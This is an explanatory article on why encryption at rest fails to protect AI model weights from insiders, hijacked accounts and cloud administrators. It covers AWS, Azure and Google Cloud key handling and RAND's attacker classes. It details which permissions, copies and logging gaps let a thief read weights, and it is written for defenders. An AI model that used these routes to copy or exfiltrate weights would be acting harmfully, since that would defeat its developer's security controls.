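# Stolen model weights: how insiders, cloud administrators and hijacked accounts get past encryption at rest

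## What does it mean to keep model weights encrypted at rest?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, which its developer stores as files. Encryption at rest keeps those files scrambled on disk so that nobody can read them without a key. Developers who rent computing from a cloud company can let its services encrypt the files and manage the keys. Those services then decrypt the files for any person or program with the right permissions. This works well against someone who steals a disk, but much less well against an employee with a valid account or an outsider who has taken one over, and worst of all against someone who can change the permissions. In those cases, the remaining protection depends on where the keys are stored and who can change the rules for using them.

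### The weights as a file

The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights as the part of an AI system to focus on protecting, because they hold the result of all the expensive work that went into developing the model. Reproducing a leading model from scratch takes the training data, the algorithmic improvements and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

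Someone who has a copy of the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. Many engineers have to know it, and it is small enough for one of them to memorize and take out. RAND thought a thief might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions, and the developer has no way to recall it.

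The file's size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), or 1 terabyte (TB).

Developers of closed models rarely publish such figures, so the examples here are open-weight models, which anyone may download. Mistral describes its Large 4 as a 1-trillion-parameter model. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives a more exact count of about 1.05 trillion and dates the release of the weights to 29 October 2026. At 8 bits, the formula predicts a size of about 1,050 GB. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, lists the 8-bit version at 1,115 GB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits. The formula predicts 1.4 TB, but the download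 is 1.56 TB, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Both estimates are slightly low, probably because real files include scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

RAND counts the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are easier to monitor in transit than a password list. That is true, but a much smaller version of a model can still be quite close to the original. Unsloth also offers Mistral Large 4 at 605 GB and at 233 GB, the latter a fifth of the full size. The 233 GB version is labelled "1-bit" but uses nearer 1.8 bits per parameter. In Unsloth's tests, its top choice of next token matched the full model's about 91% of the time, and Unsloth expects it to fit on a desktop machine with 256 GB of memory.

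### Two keys for one file

The large cloud providers now encrypt stored files whether or not the customer asks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has encrypted every new upload to S3, its file storage service, since January 2023. Google Cloud encrypts all customer content with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it encrypts its weights at rest, because storing them unencrypted on these services would be hard. The provider controls the encryption keys by default, and at Google one key may protect the data of several customers. A customer that wants to set the rules for how its key is used has to create one in the provider's key management service, which holds keys and uses them on behalf of callers with permission.

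Both companies use a scheme called envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data key encrypts the file. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. (AWS mostly calls its wrapping keys "KMS keys", and Google calls its own "key encryption keys".) In the notation that AWS uses for the general idea, slightly relabelled:

- encrypted file = Encrypt(data key, file)
- wrapped data key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

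When someone uploads a file to S3, the storage service requests a data key from the key management service, which generates one and returns two versions, one readable and one wrapped. The storage service encrypts the file with the readable version, removes that version from memory as soon as it can, and stores the wrapped version next to the encrypted file. The wrapped version is safe to leave there because it is useless without the wrapping key.

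Reading the file back reverses the process:

1. A person or program asks the storage service for the file.
2. The storage service sends the wrapped data key to the key management service.
3. The key management service checks that the request has permission to use the wrapping key. If it does, the service unwraps the data key and returns it to the storage service.
4. The storage service decrypts the file, discards the data key and sends the readable contents to whoever asked.

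The caller never handles a key. AWS tells customers that they don't have to name the key when they download an encrypted file, as long as they have permission to decrypt with it. The owner's staff don't hold a secret decryption key that a thief would lack. They have credentials, and the cloud services decrypt the file if the account's permissions allow it.

Google's version splits data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and gives each chunk its own data key. A 1 TB file would therefore involve at least a hundred or so keys, and a leaked data key would expose only one chunk. When a job requests a chunk, the storage system checks that the job may read it, and Keystore, Google's central store of wrapping keys, checks that the storage system may use the wrapping key.

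The main reason to use two layers is that a few wrapping keys in one place are easier to guard than many data keys scattered across storage. Google calls the result a chokepoint, a single place where it can enforce and audit access. Two layers are also more convenient, because a developer who wants to protect the same file under a different wrapping key can re-encrypt the 32-byte data key without re-encrypting the terabyte of data.

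AWS's logs of key use can record which stored file a request concerned, because S3 attaches the file's identifier to the data key when it encrypts, and decryption fails if a later request presents a different identifier. However, AWS also offers a cheaper setting that reuses one intermediate key across a whole storage area for a limited time. With that setting on, the logs identify only the storage area, not the individual file.

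The wrapping key also needs protecting, and if it is encrypted under a third key, that key needs protecting in turn. According to AWS, one key eventually has to remain in plaintext. At Google, a smaller system called Root Keystore protects the keys in Keystore, and a master key protects Root Keystore. That master key is held in the working memory of a limited number of dedicated machines. Its backup copies are on secure hardware in physical safes that only a few Google employees can open.

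### What a hardware security module adds

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. AWS keeps its customers' wrapping keys in modules validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and the keys never leave those modules unencrypted.

An intruder cannot copy the wrapping key and use it to decrypt stolen files elsewhere. Every unwrapping has to go through the key management service, which checks permissions and can log the request for the customer. The developer can also disable the key or withdraw a permission, after which a thief who has only encrypted files and wrapped data keys cannot decrypt the files.

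Google's Keystore also prevents its wrapping keys from being exported, but it runs on regular machines in Google's production fleet. Enforcement therefore depends more on Google's software and its control over those machines than on a sealed device.

The module protects only the wrapping key. Data keys have to leave the module because the file is decrypted outside it; AWS's *Generate data keys* describes them as keys returned to the customer for use outside the service. Tamper-resistant hardware also doesn't prevent dishonest requests. If the account's permissions allow a request, the module unwraps the data key, regardless of who is using the account.

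### Roles, permissions and key policies

A permission allows a particular action on a particular thing, such as reading files in one storage area. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. AWS recommends roles over individual user accounts with long-lived credentials, because a role's credentials expire.

A key policy is the set of rules attached to a wrapping key that determines who may use the key and who may change the rules. Every AWS key has exactly one. According to AWS, nobody has any permission on a key unless explicitly given it, not even the key's creator or the root user, the all-powerful login that comes with the account.

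The default policy removes most of that strictness. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, a developer who creates a key through software without specifying a policy gets one with a single statement. That statement gives the account full access to the key and lets the account's administrators grant access through the same permission system that governs everything else. This is a reasonable safeguard, because if a policy names a single user and somebody later deletes that user, nobody can manage the key and the owner has to ask AWS Support for help. But it also means that whoever runs the account can get access to the key.

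Using an encryption key and managing it are separate permissions. AWS's web console for setting up keys sorts people and roles into two groups. Key users can encrypt, decrypt and request data keys. Key administrators can edit the key policy, disable the key and schedule its deletion, but these permissions don't let them decrypt anything with it. However, AWS warns that key administrators can give themselves the missing permissions by changing the policy. The separation therefore guards against accidents and casual snooping, but not against an administrator who chooses to remove it.

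Clouds also differ in whose permission the key service checks, as the security company Tenable explains in *Understanding Customer Managed Encryption Keys (CMKs) in AWS, Azure and GCP*. On AWS, the storage service requests the key with the credentials of whoever asked for the file, so that person needs permission both to read the file and to decrypt with the key. On Microsoft's Azure and on Google Cloud, the request uses an identity that belongs to the storage side, so the person asking for the file needs no permission on the key. Customers who control their key on those two clouds can still disable it or audit its use, but they can't use key permissions to let one employee read a file and block another.

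### One file, one key, two roles

The example from here on is a developer with a 1 TB model file, which holds a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. The developer keeps the file in one cloud account, with a provider whose permissions work like AWS's. One wrapping key protects the file. The key is stored in a hardware security module and has the default policy, which gives the account control of the key.

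The *loader role* belongs to the program that puts the model onto servers. It can read the file and decrypt with the key, but it cannot change any permissions, including its own. The *administrator role* creates roles and edits permissions, including the policy on the wrapping key, but at first it has no permission to decrypt. This assumption is somewhat generous to the developer, because under the default policy an administrator role with full permission over every service could decrypt from the start.

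Letting only one role read the file is realistic enough. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights. Researchers and customers send the model inputs and get outputs back, so the file can stay where it is.

In normal use, a server starts up, and the program on it takes on the loader role and requests the file. The storage service sends the wrapped data key to the key management service, which confirms that the loader role has permission, and a terabyte of readable weights arrives in the server's memory. Encryption at rest does not protect that copy. Confidential computing is designed to protect it by encrypting a program's memory while the program runs. The administrator role's control over the key is a separate weakness, which developers can avoid by keeping keys outside the account's control.

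### Which thefts it stops

Google defines encryption at rest as protection for data on disks and backup media. Suppose a technician in the example throws out a failed drive without wiping it, or a thief takes one from the data centre. The drive holds encrypted pieces of the model file and perhaps the wrapped data key. The wrapping key is in a module elsewhere, and without it the pieces are unreadable. A stolen backup is protected in the same way. Google keeps data encrypted throughout the backup process and encrypts most backup files a second time, each with its own key.

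Encryption at rest also protects data from people and software working beneath the storage service. Someone who maintains disks, or an intruder on a machine that only moves stored data around, handles encrypted chunks but can't read them. Google says this gives attackers a smaller surface to target and limits what its own engineers can see. According to Google, an attacker would need all the chunks of the data and all their keys.

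On AWS, encryption at rest also protects a developer who has been careless with permissions. Suppose the developer in the example adds a third role for a data analyst and, to save time, gives it read access to every file in the account. If the analyst requests the model file, the request fails because the role has permission to read the file but not to decrypt with the wrapping key. Tenable regards this as an advantage of the AWS design, since overly broad storage permissions are common. On Azure or Google Cloud, the same mistake would give the analyst readable weights.

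## Who might steal the weights, and what does each thief start with?

How much encryption at rest helps depends on who the thief is and what access they start with. Security teams work this out with a threat model, which lists the asset, the attacker, the attacker's starting access, and the controls still in the way. In the running example, the asset is the 1 TB model file. A burglar who takes a drive from the data centre still needs the wrapping key. The same encryption doesn't stop an engineer whose job includes using the loader role, because that engineer can already read the whole file.

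The common vocabulary for describing the attackers comes from a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, and defines five security levels. The researchers interviewed 32 experts according to the methods chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. The 32 included 14 people from frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), four independent experts who had worked at such companies, six government national security staff and six people from the security industry. Only two were specialists in insider threats.

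Others have since adopted the scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, keeps the classes and levels unchanged and applies them to protecting research ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, describes some developers' security promises as covering "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", the name of RAND's third class.

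### Five classes of attacker

"OC" stands for operational capacity. Each security level should probably stop most attackers in the OC class with the same number, although SL5 is defined only as a level for which this "could plausibly be claimed".

| Class | Rough size of the operation | Access at the start | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | None | SL1 |
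| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | None | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | None for a syndicate, a great deal for an insider | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | State powers, such as intercepting communications | SL4 |
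| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The classes rank attackers mostly by people, time and money, and attackers in each class can do everything those in lower classes can. Insiders fit this scale badly, because an insider with no budget or hacking skills is still dangerous because of their access. Nevo and colleagues put insiders in OC3 because a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as a defence against a crime syndicate, though the measures only partly overlap.

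OC3 includes both a gang of ten professional hackers and a researcher who can use the loader role. Grouping them makes sense for planning a security budget, but the gang starts with no access to the model file, while the researcher starts with full access. The class therefore gives a fair idea of an attacker's capability, but not of whether encryption will hinder them.

### Which routes are likely to work?

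The nine categories of attack route are running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated networks or tapping communications, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The researchers included a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

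Experts then helped to score each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1. An attack counts as a success if it gets the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

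The chance is also for a single operation, and the chance that at least one operation succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If a route works 20% of the time and five groups try it independently, that chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

These are the scores that bear most directly on encrypted weights:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff, for example by phishing) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
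| Using credentials that someone left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Privilege escalation (turning some access into more) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
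| Penetrating secure hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two rows, which cover direct attacks on the encryption and on devices such as hardware security modules, have the lowest scores in the table. By these estimates, an amateur with $1,000 has a better chance of tricking an employee (40–60%) than a state agency on a standard operation has of getting into secure hardware (20–40%). Nevo and colleagues mention a phishing service within that budget, reportedly sold for $400 a month, that can get past multifactor authentication.

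A stolen login may not be enough to access the weights, so privilege escalation matters. Its score rises from 2 for amateurs to 5 for crime syndicates (OC3). A syndicate with a foothold in a company with basic security can therefore probably gain more access than it started with.

Misconfiguration never scores above 3, even for the strongest states, presumably because attackers can only exploit a mistake that already exists, whatever their budget. Such mistakes are common, though. Nevo and colleagues cite a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches, over 11% of which involved an organisation accidentally disclosing its own information.

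The score for bribery rises from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3. The category includes persuasion as well as payment, and the employee may not realise who is asking or why.

The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Each score is therefore a judgement about where opinion centred rather than an average. Experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and about the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about recruiting and coercing people, so the 4 for bribery deserves less confidence than the 5 for social engineering. A leading AI developer should also be a harder target than the average company in the scoring rules. But the scores date from 2024, when Nevo and colleagues already expected AI to help with targeted phishing and marked social engineering and password cracking as routes that could change very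 rapidly.

For the later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about the theft of research ideas. The experts thought even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed credentials and misconfiguration or use social engineering, mainly because of defenders' human and process failures. This agrees with the earlier study but isn't independent confirmation, because the two share authors and the later one concerns ideas rather than weights.

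### What the security levels ask of encryption

The lowest security level, SL1, requires at least 128-bit encryption of the weights. SL2 requires 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system. Nevo and colleagues give Google's Keystore as an example, so a developer on a large cloud gets much of this by default.

SL2 is stricter about decryption keys, which should themselves require authentication so that protection doesn't depend only on software checking permissions. For example, a password or a device could help generate the keys. It isn't clear that the usual AWS permission check meets this requirement.

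Neither arrangement would stop an employee who can log in and has permission to read the file. Nevo and colleagues leave insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while calling them "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. A developer can therefore fully meet the SL2 encryption requirements and have no defense against theft by its own staff.

An intruder who hijacks an employee's account can act with that employee's permissions, so the encryption works no better against the intruder than it would against the employee. SL2 is supposed to stop most OC2 attackers, who have a 60–80% chance of success with social engineering against a company with basic security. Its main defense against hijacking is to require staff to log in with hardware security keys, small devices that resist phishing and so make accounts harder to take over.

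The benchmark starts to address insiders at SL3, where defenders have to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. It restricts which staff can reach the weights and how they can use them, and Nevo and colleagues note that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as staff. SL4 adds confidential computing. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, which Nevo and colleagues considered impossible to achieve in 2024. Their overviews of the levels above SL2 don't include a longer encryption key, but SL5 does ban alternative ways to retrieve keys. The ban would close off a route for thieves, though it would also remove a fallback for the developer.

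The levels are benchmarks, not certificates. Extra effort in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, perfect key storage doesn't help if a researcher has left an unprotected copy on another server. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

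### Four starting positions

To judge whether encryption at rest will stop a thief, it is more useful to know what access they start with than what class of attacker they are. The table covers four thieves in the running example, where cloud permissions work like AWS's.

| Starting position | What the thief already holds | What encryption at rest still blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen user login | The user's permissions, for as long as the login works | Reading the model file, if the user has no permission to decrypt it. Nothing, if the user can take on the loader role |
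| Outsider with an administrator's login | The power to create roles and edit permissions, including the policy on the wrapping key | Reading the file at first, but only until the thief grants a role permission to decrypt. The wrapping key itself stays in its module |
| Employee | The permissions that come with the job, plus knowledge of the systems and of where copies are | Reading files that the employee's roles have no permission to decrypt. Nothing, for staff who can use the loader role |
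| Provider operator | Some access to the disks, machines or support systems beneath the account, but no role inside it | Reading stolen disks and backups. It does not protect weights in the memory of a running server |

The first row is worse on Azure and Google Cloud, where a stolen login that can read the storage area can read the weights.

Thieves can also move between rows. An outsider with an ordinary login may gain an administrator's access. A state can train someone and help that person get hired as an employee. Nevo and colleagues score this tactic at 1 for everyone up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A developer that has considered only outside hackers may therefore face a state-backed thief in the third row.

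Job titles don't reliably show who can get the encryption keys. Experts told Nevo and colleagues that even systems with several layers of access control and encryption may have "break glass" access, which bypasses the normal controls for emergencies or compliance. Someone in operations or the legal department may hold this access, and it can include every relevant encryption key. This particularly worried the researchers, partly because some of the people with such access are not technical and are easier to attack. A lawyer with emergency access to the keys may be at least as valuable a target as an administrator for a thief trying to get past the encryption.

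Each row of the table applies separately to each copy of the model. Developers make backups, and training leaves behind checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through the process. Researchers may also make temporary copies and forget about them. An employee is more likely than an outsider to know where these copies are. If one is in a storage area with looser permissions, the table has to be redone for that copy, because the strict policy on the main file's key doesn't protect it.

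The provider operator is the hardest of the four to place, because RAND's five classes don't mention the cloud company's own staff. The closest of the 38 routes is probably the one through vendors with access to the developer's information. That route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. At SL1 and SL2, a large cloud provider counts mostly as a protection, because its guarded data centres meet the physical security requirements.

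At SL3, the machines that store the weights may no longer run other organisations' work, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. Taken literally, the second rule is hard to reconcile with ordinary cloud storage, in which the provider's service decrypts the file. Nevo and colleagues also warn that encryption alone doesn't protect data from someone with physical access to a machine, who can tamper with the machine and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. The provider's internal controls determine how much of this its operators could do in practice.

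### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights had occurred as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches, including one of Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed theft seems to have become public in 2026 either.

Nevo and colleagues count one definite leak of a model that was then among the best available, and a second that is debatable. They cite press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the 2024 leak. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes theft from leakage, which is presumably why these cases don't contradict its finding. The result for the developer is much the same either way, because it can't recall the copies.

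The largest public accusations of copying in 2026 concern distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned that six AI firms based in China had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Encryption at rest doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier sends questions to the model as a customer would and never touches the weight file.

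RAND nonetheless includes distillation among its 38 routes, because its study covers imitating a model as well as stealing the file. RAND scored it only 2 for both OC3 and OC4. If the agencies are right, that score may now be too low, although copying some of a model's abilities is easier than reproducing all of them.

The public record of weight theft probably undercounts thefts, especially those by the most capable attackers. Nevo and colleagues point out that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a developer has to notice the copying itself.

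Developers may also keep what they do find to themselves. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security most needed work. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, and better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second. The second choice suggests that they think too little of this information is shared.

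The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence that no criminal has put stolen frontier weights into wide circulation, but very weak evidence that no state has them. A criminal would have reason to sell or post a stolen model, and a copy in open circulation would be hard to miss, while a state could run its copy in private for years.

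## Why does encryption at rest not stop someone using an authorised account?

The storage service decrypts the model file for any request made with the right permissions. A thief using an authorised account already has those permissions, so they receive readable weights without having to break the encryption, find a key or change a setting.

### One read of the model file

Suppose an outsider in the running example has hijacked the loader role, which can read the 1 TB model file and decrypt with its wrapping key. The outsider signs a request for the file with the role's credentials. AWS requires a valid signature on every request for a file protected this way, and the role's credentials produce one. AWS also requires an encrypted connection, which protects the file from eavesdroppers but not from the outsider who requested it.

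The read then works the same way as when a server starts up. The storage service confirms that the signature is valid and that the role may read the file. The key management service confirms that the role may decrypt, then unwraps the data key, and the outsider receives a terabyte of readable weights. None of these checks identifies the person using the role.

A developer can attach conditions to a permission, such as requiring requests to come from its own network. This may well stop a thief who has copied the credentials to a machine outside that network. But this is access control, and would protect an unencrypted file equally well.

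AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* says that someone with permission reads an encrypted file the same way as an unencrypted one. For example, customers can create a link that gives anyone who has it access to a particular file, and the link works the same way whether or not the file is encrypted.

### Why a longer key doesn't help

A 128-bit key is more than enough to stop someone who steals a drive from guessing the key. The thief would have to try about 2¹²⁷ keys on average, or 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would take about five trillion years at a billion billion guesses per second. A 256-bit key multiplies the work by 2¹²⁸.

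The outsider with the loader role doesn't have to guess the key, so a longer key doesn't make the attack harder. Neither does a stronger cipher, or a second layer of encryption if the same service removes both. AWS sells a two-layer option that encrypts each file with a data key from the key management service, then again with a separate key that the storage service manages. AWS presents it as a way to meet compliance rules that require multiple layers. The storage service decrypts both layers itself, so a caller with permission still gets back a readable file.

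The second layer could help if somebody found a flaw in one of the layers. But Nevo and colleagues rated exploiting such flaws as much less promising than tricking staff, so a developer should probably spend money on other defences first.

### Why one login often opens both the file and the key

A thief needs two separate permissions, one to read the file and one to use the key. In the running example, the file and the key are in one cloud account, and the default key policy puts them under the same permission system, so a single login may already have both permissions.

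Separating them further runs into a practical problem, which is that somebody has to be able to read the file. A tutorial from Amazon, AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls*, shows how far the separation can go. It sets up three roles:

- One role manages the storage area but cannot read the files in it.
- Another manages the key but cannot decrypt with it.
- The last manages neither, but can read the files and use the key.

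This design separates the two kinds of administrator well. But a thief who only wants to read the file would target the last role, which corresponds to the loader role in the running example. That role needs both permissions because a program that loads a model needs readable weights.

Moving the key to a different cloud account, which AWS also allows, doesn't change this. The loader role would still need permission to decrypt with the key, and anyone who hijacked the role would get that permission too. A separate account is more useful against a hijacked administrator.

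A role meant for one program may also be available to others. In the tutorial, the role with read access belongs to a server, and AWS notes that every application on the server can use the role's credentials. If the developer's model servers also run a monitoring tool and a log collector, an attacker who takes over either one may be able to request the model file, even though neither program needs to read it. Running fewer programs on those servers and letting fewer people log in to them would reduce this risk, but the program that loads the model would still be a target.

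The developer could also require a person to approve every load of the weights, but that would be slow for a service that starts new servers automatically when demand rises. I expect few developers would accept it for routine loading.

### How AWS, Azure and Google Cloud differ

Tenable explained that, of the three providers, only AWS can require a reader to have permission to use the key. This matters for someone like the data analyst, whose role can read every file in the account.

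Whether AWS requires it depends on which key protects the file. By default, S3 uses keys that it manages, and permission to read the file is enough. A customer can instead use a key that AWS creates and manages in the customer's account, but that key's policy lets anyone in the account who is authorised to use S3 decrypt files through S3. Customers can set the access rules only for keys they create and manage themselves. The developer in the running example has such a key, so the analyst's request fails.

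On Google Cloud, the analyst can read the file whether the developer or Google manages the key. If the developer manages it, Google Cloud can decrypt the file only while the key has not been disabled or destroyed and the storage service's own identity, called a service agent, has permission to use it. The service agent uses the key, so the analyst doesn't need permission to use it.

Azure works in much the same way. Microsoft has customers grant a "managed identity" associated with the storage account permissions on the key, and the storage service uses that identity to unwrap the account's encryption key.

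| Setup | What a reader needs | Can the developer disable the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Default key on any of the three | Permission to read the file | No |
| AWS, with a key that AWS manages in the customer's account | Permission to read the file | No |
| AWS, with the developer's own key | Permission to read the file and permission to decrypt with the key | Yes |
| Azure, with the developer's own key | Permission to read the file | Yes |
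| Google Cloud, with the developer's own key | Permission to read the file | Yes |

Only one of the five setups stops the analyst, and none hinders a thief with the loader role. The choice of provider therefore matters a good deal when a stolen login has overly broad storage access, but very little when the login is authorised to load the model.

The AWS approach also has drawbacks. Tenable points out that a single permission is easier to manage, which helps teams keep their data apart. It also warns that an attacker could exploit mistakes in more complicated key permissions to take control of a key and hold the data to ransom. A developer on Azure or Google Cloud can still protect its weights from the analyst, but only by getting the storage permissions right, because the key won't block the analyst if those permissions are wrong.

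### What a key of one's own is good for

A separate permission on the key is most useful against mistakes. AWS suggests having one team manage access to storage and another manage access to keys. If the storage team gives the wrong people access, those people still can't read the files because the key team never gave them permission to decrypt. This depends on the teams being separate in practice, because an engineer who does both jobs can easily make the same mistake in both sets of permissions.

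With a key in the key management service, the customer also gets a record of who used it, on which file and when. By default, AWS's logs leave out operations on individual files, and customers pay extra to include them, as SecurityWeek reported when automatic encryption arrived in 2023. The key's record includes failed attempts by people without permission to decrypt, so a failed attempt on the model file by the analyst's account would be a useful warning.

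The log is less helpful once somebody has hijacked the loader role. It records that the loader role decrypted the model file, as it does every time a server starts. To notice the theft, the developer would have to compare these entries with its own list of servers starting at the time, or look for other signs such as an unfamiliar network address.

The cheaper AWS setting mentioned earlier, which keeps an intermediate key in the storage service for a limited time, weakens both the key's log and the key policy check. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, later requests that use this intermediate key don't go to the key management service and aren't checked against the key policy. Each role still has to pass the check at least once, so the setting doesn't let the analyst in. But a thief using the loader role may be able to rely on a check the real loader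 passed earlier, and may not add an entry to the key's log.

The setting can cut the cost of key requests by up to 99%, and AWS designed it for workloads that read millions or billions of files. A model usually takes up far fewer files, so the saving is probably not worth it for weights.

The developer can also cut off access by disabling the key, even before knowing which account the thief is using. On AWS, requests to use a disabled key start to fail almost immediately. On Azure, attempts to read the files fail for all users, and on Google Cloud the service agent stops decrypting. Developers can't do this with the providers' default keys. For example, AWS's *Enable and disable keys* states that customers can't disable the keys that AWS manages or owns.

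Disabling the key also stops the developer's own servers from loading the model. On AWS, the developer can instead withdraw the key permission from a single role. The AWS tutorial demonstrates this by removing the reading role's permission, after which programs on the server can no longer read the data. On Azure and Google Cloud, every reader depends on the same storage identity, so withdrawing its permission on the key affects all of them. The effect on Azure can be even wider because the customer's key protects the root encryption key for the whole storage account. A developer using Azure would therefore benefit from keeping the weights in a separate storage account, so that blocking the key in an emergency doesn't take unrelated data offline.

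Rotating the key, which means replacing it with a new version, is not a substitute for disabling it. Google Cloud keeps the old versions working so that it can still decrypt existing files. On Azure, rotation re-encrypts only the account's encryption key, not the stored data. In both cases, anyone using an authorised reader's account, including a thief, can still read the data without interruption.

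Disabling the key also does nothing about a copy that the outsider has already downloaded.

### Copies that the main key doesn't protect

Strict permissions on the main model file do not protect copies of the weights encrypted under other keys, and a thief may find those copies easier to reach.

Ordinary copying can create this problem by accident. When someone copies a file on S3 without specifying an encryption setting, the copy takes the default setting of the storage area it goes to rather than the original's setting, according to AWS's *serverSideEncryption*. Suppose a researcher with permission to read the model file copies it to a shared area for an experiment, and that area still uses S3's own keys. The analyst, who couldn't read the original, can now read the copy. Disabling the original's key doesn't affect the copy.

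One way to make this less likely is to restrict write permission. According to AWS's *CopyObject*, making a copy requires permission to read the source and write to the destination. A role that only loads models onto servers doesn't need to write to storage, so the developer can leave that permission out. The role then can't leave weaker copies around the account, but this doesn't stop someone from downloading the file.

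The developer can also set a storage area to reject any upload that doesn't use a particular key. This is stricter than setting a default key, which a person making a copy can override. But AWS warns that such a rule doesn't change files already in the area. The rule also has to be in place wherever copies might end up, including areas that weren't created for model weights.

Training checkpoints are a more regular source of copies. A training program saves them so it can resume after a failure, and each one is encrypted with whatever key the program or the storage area specifies. An early checkpoint may be worth little, but one from near the end of training is probably almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. If the developer uses its tightly restricted key only for the final file, a thief can target several other versions of the model instead.

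A snapshot is a copy of an entire disk at one moment, so it includes any model weights stored on that disk. Snapshots are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as model files. By default, Microsoft encrypts Azure snapshots at rest with its own keys rather than the customer's, so a developer who disables its own key on the original model file doesn't cut off access to the snapshot.

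Inference machines, the servers that run the finished model to answer users, may also keep the weights on a local disk to avoid fetching a terabyte at every restart. Even without a deliberate copy, the operating system can write parts of memory to disk when it runs short of space, or save them after a failure in a file called a crash dump. Microsoft lists both among the places where data can end up, along with application logs, and offers an option that encrypts them. That helps if someone steals the disk, but a person logged in to the running machine with permission to read those files gets them decrypted.

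These local copies can also remain usable after an emergency shutdown of the key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes an encrypted disk attached to a running server. The disk's data key stays in the server's hardware for as long as the disk is attached, so the server can keep reading and writing even if the developer disables the wrapping key. Disabling the key takes effect only when somebody detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. To cut off a thief who is already on an inference machine, the developer therefore has to deal with the machine as well as the key.

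There may be a copy of the wrapping key. Azure lets customers back up a key and restore it to another vault, its name for a key store. Microsoft warns that disabling the original has no effect on the restored copy, which can still unwrap the same data keys. Google Cloud advises customers to identify all the files encrypted with a key before disabling it, so that they don't lose access to something they need. After a suspected theft, the developer also has to search for copies of the weights encrypted under every other key, because a hijacked account could still read those.

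## What happens when the attacker can edit the permissions?

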